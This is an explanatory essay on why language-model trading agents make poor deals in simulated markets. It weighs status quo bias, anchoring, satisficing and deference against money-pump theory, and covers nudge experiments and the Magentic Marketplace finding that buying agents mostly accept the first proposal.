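# How Language-Model Agents Lose Money in Simulated Markets, and Whether Status Quo Bias Explains It

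## Trading agents, money pumps and the pull of the status quo

A language-model agent is a language model that has a goal and a set of tools and can act over many steps. On its own, the model only reads and produces text. Software called a scaffold turns some of that text into action. At each step, the scaffold gives the model its instructions, the conversation so far and a description of the tools. The model then produces either a message to another party or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as search the listings or pay a named seller $45. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again.

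A buying agent repeats this loop as it searches, asks questions, makes offers and finally pays. An agent that runs a shop may repeat it for weeks as it answers customers, checks stock, orders from wholesalers and changes prices. No money or goods change hands until the model produces the call that transfers them, so the agent can nearly always do nothing. The status quo is whatever holds if the agent does nothing. In a market, it may be no deal, the goods the agent now holds, a posted price or a standing offer.

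Researchers have put language-model agents into simulated markets, negotiation games and a few real shops, and the agents often trade badly. They take the first proposal, settle near the opening price, give discounts to customers who ask, and sometimes accept deals that lose money. One possible explanation, drawn from research on human decisions, is status quo bias, a tendency to keep things as they are even when a change would be somewhat better. This seems at first to fit poorly, because an agent attached to what it has should be hard to persuade to trade. Whether it fits depends on some bargaining terms and on an old argument about how an agent's preferences can make it lose money.

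### A haggle in numbers

Suppose a seller has a lamp that costs $30 to replace, and a buyer values it at $70. Each is a principal, a person or business with an agent that trades on its behalf. The seller's reservation price, the lowest price at which selling is no worse than keeping the lamp, is $30. The buyer's reservation price, the highest price worth paying, is $70. If the agents agree on $45, the seller gains $15 and the buyer gains $25. Each side's gain is its surplus, the difference between the agreed price and its reservation price. The surpluses add up to $40 at any price, so haggling only moves surplus from one principal to the other, but if the agents fail to agree, neither principal gains any surplus.

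A sale at $28 would be a losing deal for the seller, who would do better with no deal. An inferior deal is milder, since it is better than no deal but worse than another that was available. If the buyer's agent pays $45 while a shop next door has the same lamp for $38, the buyer still gains $25 but could have gained $32. An agent that accepts a losing deal has misjudged or ignored its principal's reservation price, while one that accepts an inferior deal may only have searched too briefly.

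Exploitability is how much a counterparty can gain at the principal's expense by choosing its offers, timing or wording. Decision theorists' standard way of showing it at its most extreme is the money pump.

### The money pump

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that returns it to its starting goods with less money. For example, suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, each by more than a dollar. If it starts with A, it will trade A and $1 for B, then B and $1 for C, then C and $1 for A. It now holds A again and is $3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

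Such preferences can seem reasonable when each pair is considered separately. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a professor choosing among three contracts. The professor prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate post at $5,500, and the associate post to an assistant post at $6,000, because at each step the prestige outweighs a small difference in pay. But the professor also prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because the $1,000 difference in pay outweighs the prestige. A dean who charges $20 for each change of contract can therefore lead the professor through all three and back to the original one, collecting $60.

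One objection is that a sensible agent would foresee the money pump, and Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats this simple version. Suppose the agent in the A, B and C example knows all three offers in advance. It can reason backwards from the last offer, where it would pay to return to A, and see that accepting the second offer means ending up with A and $3 less. It prefers to stop at B, so it makes only one swap, paying $1 for something it prefers to A.

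Gustafsson answers by reordering the offers. The agent holds A, and accepting any offer ends the dealings. The trader first asks for $1 to go away. If the agent refuses, the trader offers C for A, and if it refuses again, B for A. The agent reasons backwards from the last offer, where it would take B because it prefers B to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between C and B, and it would take C. That makes the first offer a choice between A minus $1 and C. The agent prefers A to C by more than $1, so it pays. Its foresight has led it to pay for A, which it could have kept for free by refusing every offer. If its preferences are robust enough, Gustafsson extends the scheme until the agent pays more than $1,000,000.

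This argument concerns rationality and does not predict losses. Gustafsson counts preferences as irrational if any possible situation would exploit them, however unlikely, and he requires that the agent know the whole set-up in advance. A counterparty in a market, however, can hide its next offer, and the crude three-dollar version is enough to exploit an agent that judges each trade as though it were the last.

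### Options the agent cannot rank

Another problem, besides cycles, is that an agent may have no ranking between two options, which is different from finding them equally good. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, tests for the difference by adding a dollar to one option. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot gets the extra dollar. But someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. Philosophers call this lack of ranking a preferential gap, and preferences with gaps are incomplete.

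A-plus is the egg with the dollar, A is the egg alone and B is the album. The agent prefers A-plus to A but does not rank B against either. It starts with A-plus. A trader offers B, and the agent swaps because it has no objection. The trader then offers A for B, and the agent swaps again for the same reason. It has lost a dollar, though its preferences contain no cycle.

As an exploitation scheme this is weak. Nothing compels the agent to make either swap, and if it stops halfway the trader has merely exchanged an album for an egg and a dollar. Gustafsson points this out himself and builds a stricter version. The agent holds the egg and faces four offers, known in advance, any of which ends the dealings if accepted:

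1. pay $1 and keep the egg;
2. pay $2 and keep the egg;
3. swap the egg for the album;
4. swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

Assume the gap between egg and album is wide enough that a few dollars either way would not make the agent prefer one to the other. Assume also that the agent is cautious, meaning it avoids a path that might end worse than the alternative and cannot end better. At offer 4 it might go either way. At offer 3, refusing could leave it with the album less $1 and could not lead to anything it prefers to the album, so it accepts. Offer 2 is then a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and again it might go either way. At offer 1, refusing might leave it with the egg less $2 and cannot lead to anything it prefers to the egg less $1, so it pays the dollar, even though refusing all four offers would have left it with the egg for free.

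### Refusing to swap

A simple defence against money pumps is to refuse to trade between two options in either direction, which looks very much like status quo bias. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth describes an agent that prefers whichever pizza it already has, mushroom or pepperoni, and won't swap it for the other. He pictures the agent as a committee of two who must both approve any change. One cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms, so each vetoes the swap that would take away its topping. Both would approve a trade for a pizza with both toppings.

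In the egg example, an agent that follows this rule and holds A-plus refuses the album because it does not prefer the album, so the pump never starts. It also refuses all four of Gustafsson's offers, since it prefers none of them to the egg it holds. The rule protects any agent whose preferences contain no cycles, however many gaps they have. An agent that accepts only trades it strictly prefers ranks each holding above the one before. To finish with its original goods and less money, it would have to reach something it ranks below its starting point through a series of strict improvements, which is possible only if its preferences contain a cycle.

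Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, argues on this ground that agents can protect themselves from harm by keeping the status quo until someone offers an unambiguously better option. *Choices without preferences* (2025), an article in *Psychological Review*, treats choosing between unranked options as a separate problem from preference itself, and its simulations give an idea of how well the rule performs. Pairs of artificial traders each held two goods with two attributes, and ranked one good above another only if it was at least as good on both attributes and better on one. Both traders received the same offers over 50 rounds. One declined every trade its preferences did not require, while the other decided such cases at random. In a million runs, the random trader ended with a definitely better bundle only 0.24% of the time, while the trader that declined often did.

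A third trader treated its own past choices as precedents and stayed consistent with them. With a perfect memory, it beat the refuser in 0.34% of runs and never lost to it. When each precedent had a 10% chance of being lost in each round, the refuser did much better. Refusal needs no memory, which is an advantage for an agent that may lose track of a long conversation.

### Does refusal make coherent preferences unnecessary?

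Thornley disputes a claim common in AI safety, that theorems show an agent must either act as if it maximised expected utility, a single numerical score averaged over the possible outcomes, or follow strategies that are worse by its own standards. He went through the theorems that writers cite and found none that shows this. In the best known, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms, one of which is completeness. The theorem contains nothing about exploitation. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that agents who violate the axioms can be exploited, but they rest on assumptions about how agents choose.

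Thornley denies one of those assumptions. His agent follows a policy of never settling for an option it ranks below one it turned down earlier. If it has traded the egg and the dollar for the album, it keeps the album when someone offers the egg alone. Unlike Wentworth's committee, this agent may make the first swap. Thornley proves that the policy never requires an agent to choose against its own preferences, provided the agent can reason backwards, knows what offers are coming and has transitive strict preferences.

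A commenter on Thornley's post objected that a theorem of this sort is easy to produce. Suppose an agent puts a price on every switch between states of the world, and no round trip ever loses it money. If it would pay to go from A to B and from B to C, it cannot also be willing to go from C back to A for nothing. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it rules out only cycles. The theorem also assumes completeness, as the commenter had acknowledged, because an agent with a price for every switch has no gaps in its preferences.

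Gustafsson rejects Thornley's policy for a different reason. By the time the agent is offered the bare egg, it can no longer have the egg with the dollar. It has no preference between the options that remain, and Gustafsson sees no reason why an unavailable option should rule out one of them. He classes the policy as a form of resolute choice, which means sticking to a plan because one has adopted it, and holds that a past plan gives no reason to act once the circumstances that justified it have passed. He adds that wanting to avoid money pumps is not enough to support the policy, because completing one's preferences would also avoid them.

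This objection matters little to a principal. Gustafsson may be right that rationality doesn't require the agent to follow the policy at the second offer, but a business wants to know whether its agent will lose the dollar, and an agent that reliably follows the policy will not lose it.

The more serious challenge is that Wentworth changed his mind. Four years after the pizza committee, he argued in *Why Not Subagents?*, written with a colleague, that he had overlooked how refusing trades can keep a committee from an outcome all its members prefer. Suppose one member prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while the other prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. The committee holds mushroom and can get pepperoni only by trading for anchovy first. Both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but the first vetoes the trade for anchovy, and the second would veto the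 trade from anchovy to pepperoni, so the committee keeps mushroom.

The two members would do better to agree beforehand that each will sometimes waive the veto, with the probabilities set so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. They would then get less mushroom and more pepperoni, which both prefer. Wentworth concludes that agents with gaps in their preferences have an incentive to fill them, and so to become utility maximisers. The argument works only if the members agree about which offers are likely to come, a condition stated in the post.

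The agent can also get the pepperoni without filling the gap in its preferences. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes a rule by which the agent compares whole plans and picks one that is acceptable at the time of choosing. Such an agent takes anchovy as a step towards pepperoni, and never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. In the discussion of the paper, a critic answered that once the agent has picked its plan, it will behave as though its preferences were complete. Part of the disagreement was over the meaning of "no preference", which the critic read as an instruction not to trade, while Petersen's rule leaves the agent free to pick either option.

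So an agent can be safe from money pumps without being fully coherent. It is enough to avoid cyclic preferences and refuse swaps between options it hasn't ranked, and neither takes much intelligence. But an agent that refuses these swaps misses any gains it could reach only by first making one. An agent that plans ahead can collect those gains if it has some idea of what offers are coming, though a trader in an open market often has very little.

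### What people do with what they hold

People tend to keep what they already have. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave questionnaires to 486 economics and government students. One question asked them to imagine an inheritance from a great-uncle. In the neutral version, they inherited money and chose one of up to four investments for it. In the other versions, most of the inheritance was already in one of those investments, and students were told that the costs of changing were insignificant. The options were the same, but students chose an investment more often when they already held it.

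Samuelson and Zeckhauser extrapolated that if two candidates would otherwise split the vote evenly, the incumbent would win by 59% to 41%. Status quo bias was weaker when people had a strong preference and stronger when they had more options. It also appeared in the real choices that Harvard employees made about health plans and that faculty across the United States made about retirement investments.

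Ownership has a similar effect. In 1989 Jack Knetsch gave some participants a mug and others a bar of chocolate, then let them trade. Since chance decides who gets what, about half should end up with the item they like less and want to swap. *Is the Endowment Effect Due to Incomparability?* explains this reasoning and reports that about 10% actually traded. This is an example of what economists call the endowment effect, in which people demand more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it. *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, by Thaler, Knetsch and Daniel Kahneman, gives the example of an economist who had bought Bordeaux at $10 a bottle. The wine now fetched $200 at auction, and the economist would neither sell a bottle at that price nor buy another.

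The usual explanation is loss aversion, meaning that people dislike giving up the mug more than they like gaining it. The theory of incomplete preferences suggests another explanation, that people who cannot say exactly what a mug is worth to them may decline to trade at any price within the uncertain range, much as Wentworth's committee does. *Choices Without Preferences* tested this with a hypothetical university mug. Students who imagined owning it would sell above $11.23 on average, and would-be buyers would pay up to $7.02. Other students, who owned nothing, chose between the mug and money. Those asked for the lowest sum they would take over the mug said $9.50, while those asked for the highest sum at which they would still take the mug said $7.36.

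The pain of loss does not easily explain a gap that appears without ownership. The gap between buyers and sellers was about twice as large, but the difference between the two gaps fell just short of statistical significance, so the study does not settle whether ownership has an additional effect. Mandler goes further and treats the endowment effect as a consequence of rational choice. Nebel, in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that status quo bias is fully rational in some cases. An agent that refuses to swap may therefore be biased, or it may be acting cautiously because the values are uncertain.

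Anchoring, the pull of a first number on later judgments, differs from status quo bias because the anchor need not be anything the person owns or would get by doing nothing. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974 that people who had watched a rigged wheel stop at 10 gave a median estimate of 25% for the share of United Nations members that are African countries. The median was 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. *Preference Change Through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes how thinking about the digits of their social security number changes what people will pay for a bottle of wine. Similarly, a seller who opens at $65 for the lamp may pull the final price upwards, even though the buyer's status quo is no lamp and no payment.

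### Too ready to trade, or too slow

*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* distinguishes two standards that are easy to confuse. The weaker requires that nobody can pump money out of a system, and the stronger also requires the system to take any certain gains available. An agent that trades too readily fails the weaker standard. For example, it pays $75 for a lamp its principal values at $70, or starts with an egg and a dollar and makes a series of trades that leaves it with only the egg.

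An agent that trades too rarely can meet the weaker standard perfectly and still serve its principal badly. Suppose the buyer's agent has a switching threshold of $10, meaning that it gives up the status quo only for a gain of at least $10. It will then pay no more than $60 for the lamp. This leaves a margin for error in case the agent has overestimated the lamp's value, but if the only seller will not go below $62, the agent misses a gain of up to $8. The principal's accounts will include the $5 lost on the overpriced lamp but not the missed $8, so a record of completed sales will make the reluctant agent look better than it is.

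## What status quo bias would look like in a market

Samuelson and Zeckhauser defined the status quo as "doing nothing or maintaining one's current or previous decision". In their inheritance question, doing nothing and maintaining a decision are the same, because a student who does nothing leaves the money where the great-uncle had invested it. In a market the two often differ, so an agent that seems to prefer the status quo in one sense may be departing from it in another.

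### Which status quo?

Suppose a buyer's agent has a single offer, a lamp for $45. Accepting it departs from the status quo of no deal. But the agent may already treat the offer as the status quo and further search as the change. If it accepts at once, it readily gives up having no deal, perhaps because it is attached to the offer.

The status quo can also be ambiguous for a shopkeeper's agent. The lamp has a posted price of $45, and a customer asks to pay $38. The posted price stands if the agent does nothing, so a discount departs from the status quo. But if the agent has granted the last ten such requests, granting the eleventh continues its previous decisions. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) gives some reason to think an agent may favor continuing them. It describes an "inertia bias" in language models, which tend to reinforce their earlier choices whether or not those choices were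 correct. Its evidence comes from web research and mathematics rather than trade.

Keeping things as they are can require action. *CogBias* (2026), a study of biases in language models, separates status quo bias from omission bias, the tendency to judge harm done by inaction less harshly than equal harm done by action. A shop keeps a self-renewing supply contract by doing nothing, but it must act to keep one that would otherwise expire. An agent that lets the expiring contract end may prefer inaction, while one that renews it without checking other suppliers is attached to the existing arrangement.

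The money in an agent's account can be a status quo. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the best bid is what the item is worth to the bidder. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) reports that language models bid too low by an average of 2.67. When the researchers gave them a starting sum and described the payment as a deduction from it, the shortfall grew to 3.40. An agent reluctant to part with its starting sum would bid less, but according to the paper, a naive application of loss aversion predicts the opposite. The interpretation depends on whether the agent treats the money or the item as already its own.

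Researchers have to define the status quo before they see the result, because otherwise status quo bias can explain both a quick purchase and a refusal to buy. The simplest definition is the state that remains if the agent does nothing. A claim that the agent is attached to a standing offer, or to a habit of saying yes, needs separate evidence.

### A formula for accepting a trade

A logistic curve is a common way to describe yes-or-no choices that are partly random:

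P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(D − k)))

Here D is the dollar gain over the status quo (negative for a loss), k is the switching threshold in dollars, and b is the agent's sensitivity to gains. When the gain equals the threshold, the agent accepts half the time. As the gain rises above the threshold, the acceptance rate climbs towards 100%, quickly if b is large and slowly if b is small. A small b means the agent has a lot of choice noise, which is variation in its choices that does not depend on the size of the gain or loss.

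An agent with b = 1 and a threshold of $2 has a 27% chance of making a trade that gains it $1, because D − k is −1 and the probability is 1/(1 + 2.72). If the trade would lose it $1, D − k is −3 and the probability falls to 5%. The table compares this agent with three others.

| Agent | Threshold (k) | Sensitivity (b) | Accepts a $1 gain | Accepts a $1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | $0 | 1 | 73% | 27% |
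| Reluctant | $2 | 1 | 27% | 5% |
| Eager | −$2 | 1 | 95% | 73% |
| Noisy | $0 | 0.1 | 52% | 48% |

The noisy agent has no bias toward trading, but it still loses money. If a counterparty offers three trades in a row that each lose $1, the eager agent accepts all three 39% of the time, the noisy agent 11% of the time, and the reluctant agent less than once in 9,000 attempts. When trades offer larger gains, the reluctant agent forgoes little money, less than the noisy agent does. It almost always accepts a $10 gain, while the noisy agent turns it down 27% of the time.

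*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) fitted curves of this type to the choices of Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. The model chose between a sure sum and a gamble, with varying amounts and odds. When it reasoned before answering, its choices switched sharply when the gamble became worth more on average than the sure sum, which corresponds to a large b and a threshold near zero.

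They also offered it gambles with equal chances of a gain and a loss. When they altered the model's internal activations to induce fear, it accepted any possible loss only if the gamble offered an extra gain, much like a positive threshold. When they induced fear through the prompt instead, it rejected every gamble. An agent's threshold may therefore depend on its instructions as well as on the underlying model.

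### Why refusals alone cannot show inertia

The formula uses the true gain, but an agent acts on its own estimate. If the agent underestimates every gain by $2, it behaves as if it had estimated the gains correctly but had a threshold $2 higher. The buyer's agent that will pay no more than $60 for a $70 lamp may have a switching threshold of $10, or it may have no threshold and believe the lamp is worth $60. It would accept and refuse the same prices in either case, so more data of the same kind won't distinguish the two explanations.

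Varying the starting goods helps identify status quo bias. An experimenter can randomly give half the agents A and the other half B, offer each agent a trade for the other item, and then add the share of A-holders who trade to the share of B-holders who trade.

Suppose the agents think B is worth $1 more than A. Trading is then a $1 gain for an agent that holds A and a $1 loss for one that holds B, so each row of the table gives the two trading rates. The neutral agent's rates are 73% and 27%, which add up to 1. The noisy agent's rates also add up to 1, while the reluctant agent's add up to 0.32 and the eager agent's to 1.68.

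A wrong valuation doesn't change the sum of the two trading rates. If the agents overvalue B, more of them trade A for B and correspondingly fewer trade B for A. If v is how much more the agents think B is worth, the sum is P(v) + P(−v), where P(v) is the chance of accepting a trade with a perceived gain of v. With no threshold, the chance of accepting a loss equals the chance of refusing a gain of the same size, so the sum is 1 for any v. A positive threshold lowers both rates and a negative one raises both.

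With two equal groups, a sum of 1 means that half of all the agents trade, which is the benchmark for Knetsch's experiment with mugs and chocolate. About 10% actually traded in that experiment, so the sum was about 0.2. In Samuelson and Zeckhauser's extrapolated election, the challenger gets 41% whichever candidate is the incumbent, so the sum is 0.82.

The test also fits a more general theory. Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, describe an agent that picks the highest-utility option from only those that appeal to it given what it holds. An agent that holds nothing simply maximises utility. Under one of their axioms, if the agent would give up A for B, it would also be willing to choose B when it held neither, and if it would choose B when it held neither, it would be willing to keep B if it already held it.

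Applied to frequencies, the axiom means that the share of A-holders who trade for B cannot exceed the share of agents who choose B when they start with neither item. That share cannot exceed the share of B-holders who keep B, so the rates of trading A for B and B for A cannot add up to more than 1. A third group that starts with neither item would show whether holding A or holding B has the larger effect.

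Under another of their axioms, a bad enough status quo should not affect the choice among the alternatives. In their example, a person who must accept a job in Boston, accept one in San Diego or become homeless would just compare the two jobs. A buying agent with an urgent order to fill may likewise ignore "no deal", even if it favors the status quo elsewhere.

### What the swap test can miss

A strong preference can hide a threshold. If the agents think B is worth $10 more, the reluctant agent's trading rates add up to almost exactly 1, because nearly all the A-holders trade and none of the B-holders do. Noise can also hide a threshold. With b = 0.1, a $2 threshold and a $1 difference in value, the sum is 0.90, which could easily be mistaken for 1 in a small experiment. The test should therefore use goods that are close in value. It should also use more than one pair, because the bias may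 not appear in every choice. When psychologists repeated four of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions, they found clear support for status quo bias in three, but not in a choice of car colour.

The sum also doesn't measure the threshold in dollars. A researcher can estimate that figure by adding cash to one of the items and seeing how fast the trading rates change as the amount increases.

A more basic criticism is that the experimental procedure may cause the low trading rates. A person who receives a mug from an experimenter may take it as a hint that the mug is the better item. Two economists changed the procedures of exchange experiments to rule out explanations of this kind, and concluded that their results contradicted the ownership theory and supported the procedural one. A prompt may influence a language model in a similar way, so the prompt should state that the agent's item was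 chosen at random.

Researchers can also ask agents for prices. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) distinguishes exchange experiments from valuation experiments, which compare the least an agent would accept for an item with the most it would pay. In the formula without noise, a seller with threshold k demands the item's value plus k, and a buyer offers the value minus k. The gap between the two prices is 2k, and any mistake about the value again cancels out.

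Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3 named lower prices as a seller than as a buyer, the reverse of the usual human pattern. Taken at face value, this means a negative threshold. An agent that would sell an item for $8 and buy it back for $10 loses $2 each time it does both. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may have made them quote fair prices rather than prices that serve their own interests. If so, the reversed gap may reflect how a model answers questions about price more than how readily it trades. The lack of a normal gap doesn't rule out status quo bias either, since Masatlioglu and Ok show that an agent can have it without demanding more as a seller than it would pay as a buyer.

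### Shopping agents and preselected products

One experiment with shopping agents comes close to a swap test. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, sent 3,600 agents, built on six models, to a simulated grocery store. Each agent had to choose between two products in each of six categories, such as tomatoes, coffee beans and pasta. In one condition, the shop had preselected a product in every category. Half the agents in that condition saw one product of each pair preselected and half saw the other, so the agents' preferences between products cancelled out.

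The agents kept the preselected product 92% of the time with reasoning switched off and 86% of the time with high reasoning effort. Doubling the average switching rate gives the sum for the swap test, which is 0.16 without reasoning and 0.28 with it. The models differed widely. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 84% of the time without reasoning and 48% with it, which raised its sum from 0.32 to 1.04, about what an agent without inertia would produce.

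*Nudging Decision Models* (Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues, 2026) adapted the experiment to three decision models, which choose among options without generating text. The models kept the preselected product in 97.5% to 99.9% of choices, so their sums are 0.05 or less.

The agents had little reason to care which product they bought, so these results are weaker evidence of inertia than they appear. Their instructions were only to choose the product they preferred in each category, and when two options are nearly tied, even a very small threshold for switching is enough to prevent a switch. The experiment does not show that the agents would have kept the preselected coffee if the other coffee had suited their principal much better.

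The agents may also have treated the preselection as advice from the shop. In another condition, Halimeh and colleagues labelled one product in each pair as having the highest customer satisfaction, and the agents chose it 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with it. They may have followed the preselection for the same reason they followed the label. But reasoning weakened the effect of the preselection and slightly strengthened that of the label, which gave the agents something relevant to consider. This difference suggests that the two do not work in quite the same way.

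*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) gave eight models a game in which the agent picks one of several baskets of prizes and spends points to find out what they contain. In half the games, the agent could first accept or decline a default basket. Accepting the offer and keeping the default were the same act, so a high acceptance rate could come from inertia or from deference.

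Taking the default could also come from good judgment, because the default was the basket with the most points before the game weighted the prizes. Offering it raised GPT-4o's average earnings from 162.70 points to 179.54. Three other models also averaged exactly 179.54, which suggests that all four took the default every time.

### What the rival explanations predict

Researchers did not design the main market experiments to measure status quo bias. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) examined how well agents served consumers, what happened when they saw more search results, how they coped with manipulation, and whether search rankings or the order of proposals swayed them. Interpreting such experiments through the acceptance formula and the swap test is a later addition, not the experimenters' own reading. When an experiment includes no swap, the other explanations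 have to be judged by their other predictions.

If agents anchor, the final price should rise with the opening price. A seller's agent that opens at $65 should get more for the lamp than one that opens at $50, even if the buyer's agent knows both reservation prices. This knowledge matters because a high opening price may otherwise be evidence of high costs, and moving towards it may be sensible. An agent with a switching threshold has the same highest acceptable price whatever the opening price, and it more often ends with no deal. In a swap of goods with no prices mentioned, there is no number to anchor on, so the trading rates should add up to 1.

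A satisficing agent stops searching at the first option that is good enough, so if acceptable offers arrive in the reverse order, it buys from a different seller. It misses better deals, but loses money only if its standard is too low. Satisficing can look like attachment to the standing offer. An experiment can separate the two by showing agents two offers together, with one already reserved free of charge for half of them and the other reserved for the rest. A satisficing agent no longer has to search and can compare the offers, but an agent attached to its reserved offer will tend to keep it.

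The comparison works best with few options. *Limited attention and status quo bias*, by Dean, Kıbrıs and Masatlioglu, models a status quo that also attracts attention, which can explain why the bias is more common when there are more options. Samuelson and Zeckhauser similarly extrapolate that incumbency would raise a candidate's share from 25% to 38.5% in an otherwise even four-way race, a much larger proportional gain than in a two-way race. An agent with 50 offers to read may keep the reserved one because it never looked at the others.

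A deferential agent's choices depend on who asks and for what. If the counterparty asks for a swap, the agent agrees whichever item it holds, and the trading rates add up to more than 1, as they would for an eager trader. If the counterparty asks it to keep its item, it does, and the sum falls below 1, whereas an eager trader would still want to swap. Experimenters can also remove the request by letting the agent choose from a neutral menu. A deferential shopkeeper would give discounts only to customers who ask.

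The swap works slightly differently for a posted price. Half the shops could open at $40 and half at $50, with the same costs and customers. Without inertia or anchoring, both groups should move towards the same price. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a related check for ethical questions, the *reversal test*. Someone who opposes changing a quantity in either direction should be able to explain why its present value is the best one. The same applies to a shopkeeper's agent that refuses both to raise and to lower a price, though it may have an explanation if the shop has already tried other prices.

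Comparing how an agent buys and sells can distinguish misjudged value from eagerness to trade. Suppose one agent believes the $70 lamp is worth $80, while another values it correctly but has a threshold of −$10, meaning it will accept a loss of up to $10 to make a trade. Both will pay up to $80 for the lamp, so their purchases look identical. When selling, the first agent will not accept less than $80, while the second will accept as little as $60. Telling both agents the correct value should stop the first from overpaying but leave the second as eager to trade as before.

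## Taking the first proposal: Magentic Marketplace

The best-known evidence that buying agents take the first offer they receive comes from Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Microsoft researchers released in October 2025. Bansal and colleagues had language models act as assistant agents, which shopped for customers, and as service agents, which sold for restaurants and home-improvement contractors. Depending on the model and the market, the assistants bought from the first seller to make a proposal 60% to 100% of the time.

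An agent that favours first proposals so heavily may be attached to the offer it already has. But it may also have paid before any other offer arrived, in which case it had no other offers to reject out of attachment to the first. To distinguish these explanations, we need to know how proposals reach an assistant and what it has seen by the time it pays.

### From search to payment

An assistant starts with a request in plain language. For example, one customer wanted a restaurant that served a crispy flautas plate and had outdoor seating and live music. The assistant writes a search query and receives a list of businesses, ten to a page, with a name and description for each. It doesn't yet know which businesses can fill the order or at what price, so it has to message them to ask.

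A service agent can answer with text or with an order proposal, which lists the items and a total price. The assistant accepts by sending a payment that refers to the proposal. Service agents cannot search for customers, so every proposal comes from a business that the assistant has contacted.

According to Microsoft's *Marketplace Protocol*, a page of the market's documentation, agents fetch their messages from time to time, so new messages do not interrupt the assistant. *Agents*, a companion page, shows that the model chooses each next action. Suppose the assistant has written to three restaurants. It fetches its messages and finds one proposal, because the other two have not replied yet. It can pay at once, or fetch again later to check for more proposals.

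Bansal and colleagues built a small market with 33 customers and 99 businesses and a larger one with 100 customers and 300 businesses, and ran each experiment five times. Software generated all the customers and businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two amenities. Candidate businesses were then generated based on that order, with prices that varied independently, and only some had the right amenities. A restaurant could therefore sell the flautas a customer wanted at a good price but still be useless to that customer because it had no live music.

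### What a purchase is worth

The researchers scored each purchase by the customer's utility, in dollars:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes every item and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. Value is what a fully satisfied request is worth to the customer, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items.

Suppose an order has an average price of $20, so its value is $40. If the first proposal fits and costs $24, accepting it yields $16. A later proposal that fits and costs $18 would yield $22, so accepting the first one while the later one is on its way is an inferior deal. A third restaurant charges only $16 but has no outdoor seating, so its fit is 0. Buying from it is a losing deal despite the lowest price, because the customer loses the full $16.

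The formula subtracts nothing for time or messages. An assistant that holds the $24 proposal can check its messages again, and if there is a one-in-three chance that the $18 proposal will arrive, waiting is worth $2 on average. The documentation describes a proposal as a list of items and a total price, with no mention of a deadline. If the first proposal stays open, an assistant that maximised this formula would read every reply before it paid. The researchers had told the assistants to find a business that met all the requirements at the lowest price, and had given them the average total price of the order.

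### How often the first proposal won

The chart in Bansal and colleagues' announcement shows the following shares of purchases by the order in which proposals arrived. If agents chose randomly among three proposals, each proposal would receive about 33% of purchases.

| Model | First proposal | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
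| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

The chart shows no purchases for another model, Qwen3-14B, which often failed to complete payments. The mildest preference for the first proposal in the paper is GPT-4.1's in the contractor market, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

All these shares are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each rests on only about 15 purchases, perhaps three in each of the five runs. If so, the overall pattern is still very unlikely to be luck. An agent choosing at random would pick the first proposal in at least 12 of 15 purchases about once in 3,500 tries. GPT-4.1's result is weaker evidence, since random choice would produce nine or more first proposals about 3% of the time.

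The size of the advantage is much less certain. Bansal and colleagues put it at 10 to 30 times, but with so few purchases, one choice can change the ratio a lot. Sonnet 4.5 appears to have chosen the first proposal 14 times and the third once. If one of those 14 choices had gone to the third proposal instead, the ratio would have dropped from 14 to 6.5.

The researchers also tested whether a business gained from its place in the search results. They listed three identical businesses and varied only their order. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often, while Qwen3-4B chose the last position 57.1% of the time among restaurants and 66.7% among contractors. If this test was as small as the other, it could have missed a moderate preference for one position.

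Other agents do respond strongly to the order of a list. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) studied how agents choose tools, such as weather services, from listings that the providers write. When two listings were identical, placing a tool first generally raised its share of the picks by about 72 percentage points, although Claude favoured the second. These agents could see both options before choosing, so impatience cannot explain the effect.

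### Had the assistants seen the other offers?

Bansal and colleagues specify that the three businesses in the search test were identical, but they don't specify this for the proposals. If the proposals offered the same items at the same price, taking the first one cost the customer nothing and was the quickest way to finish the task. If the prices differed, the cost depends on how much they differed, which can't be determined from the selection shares.

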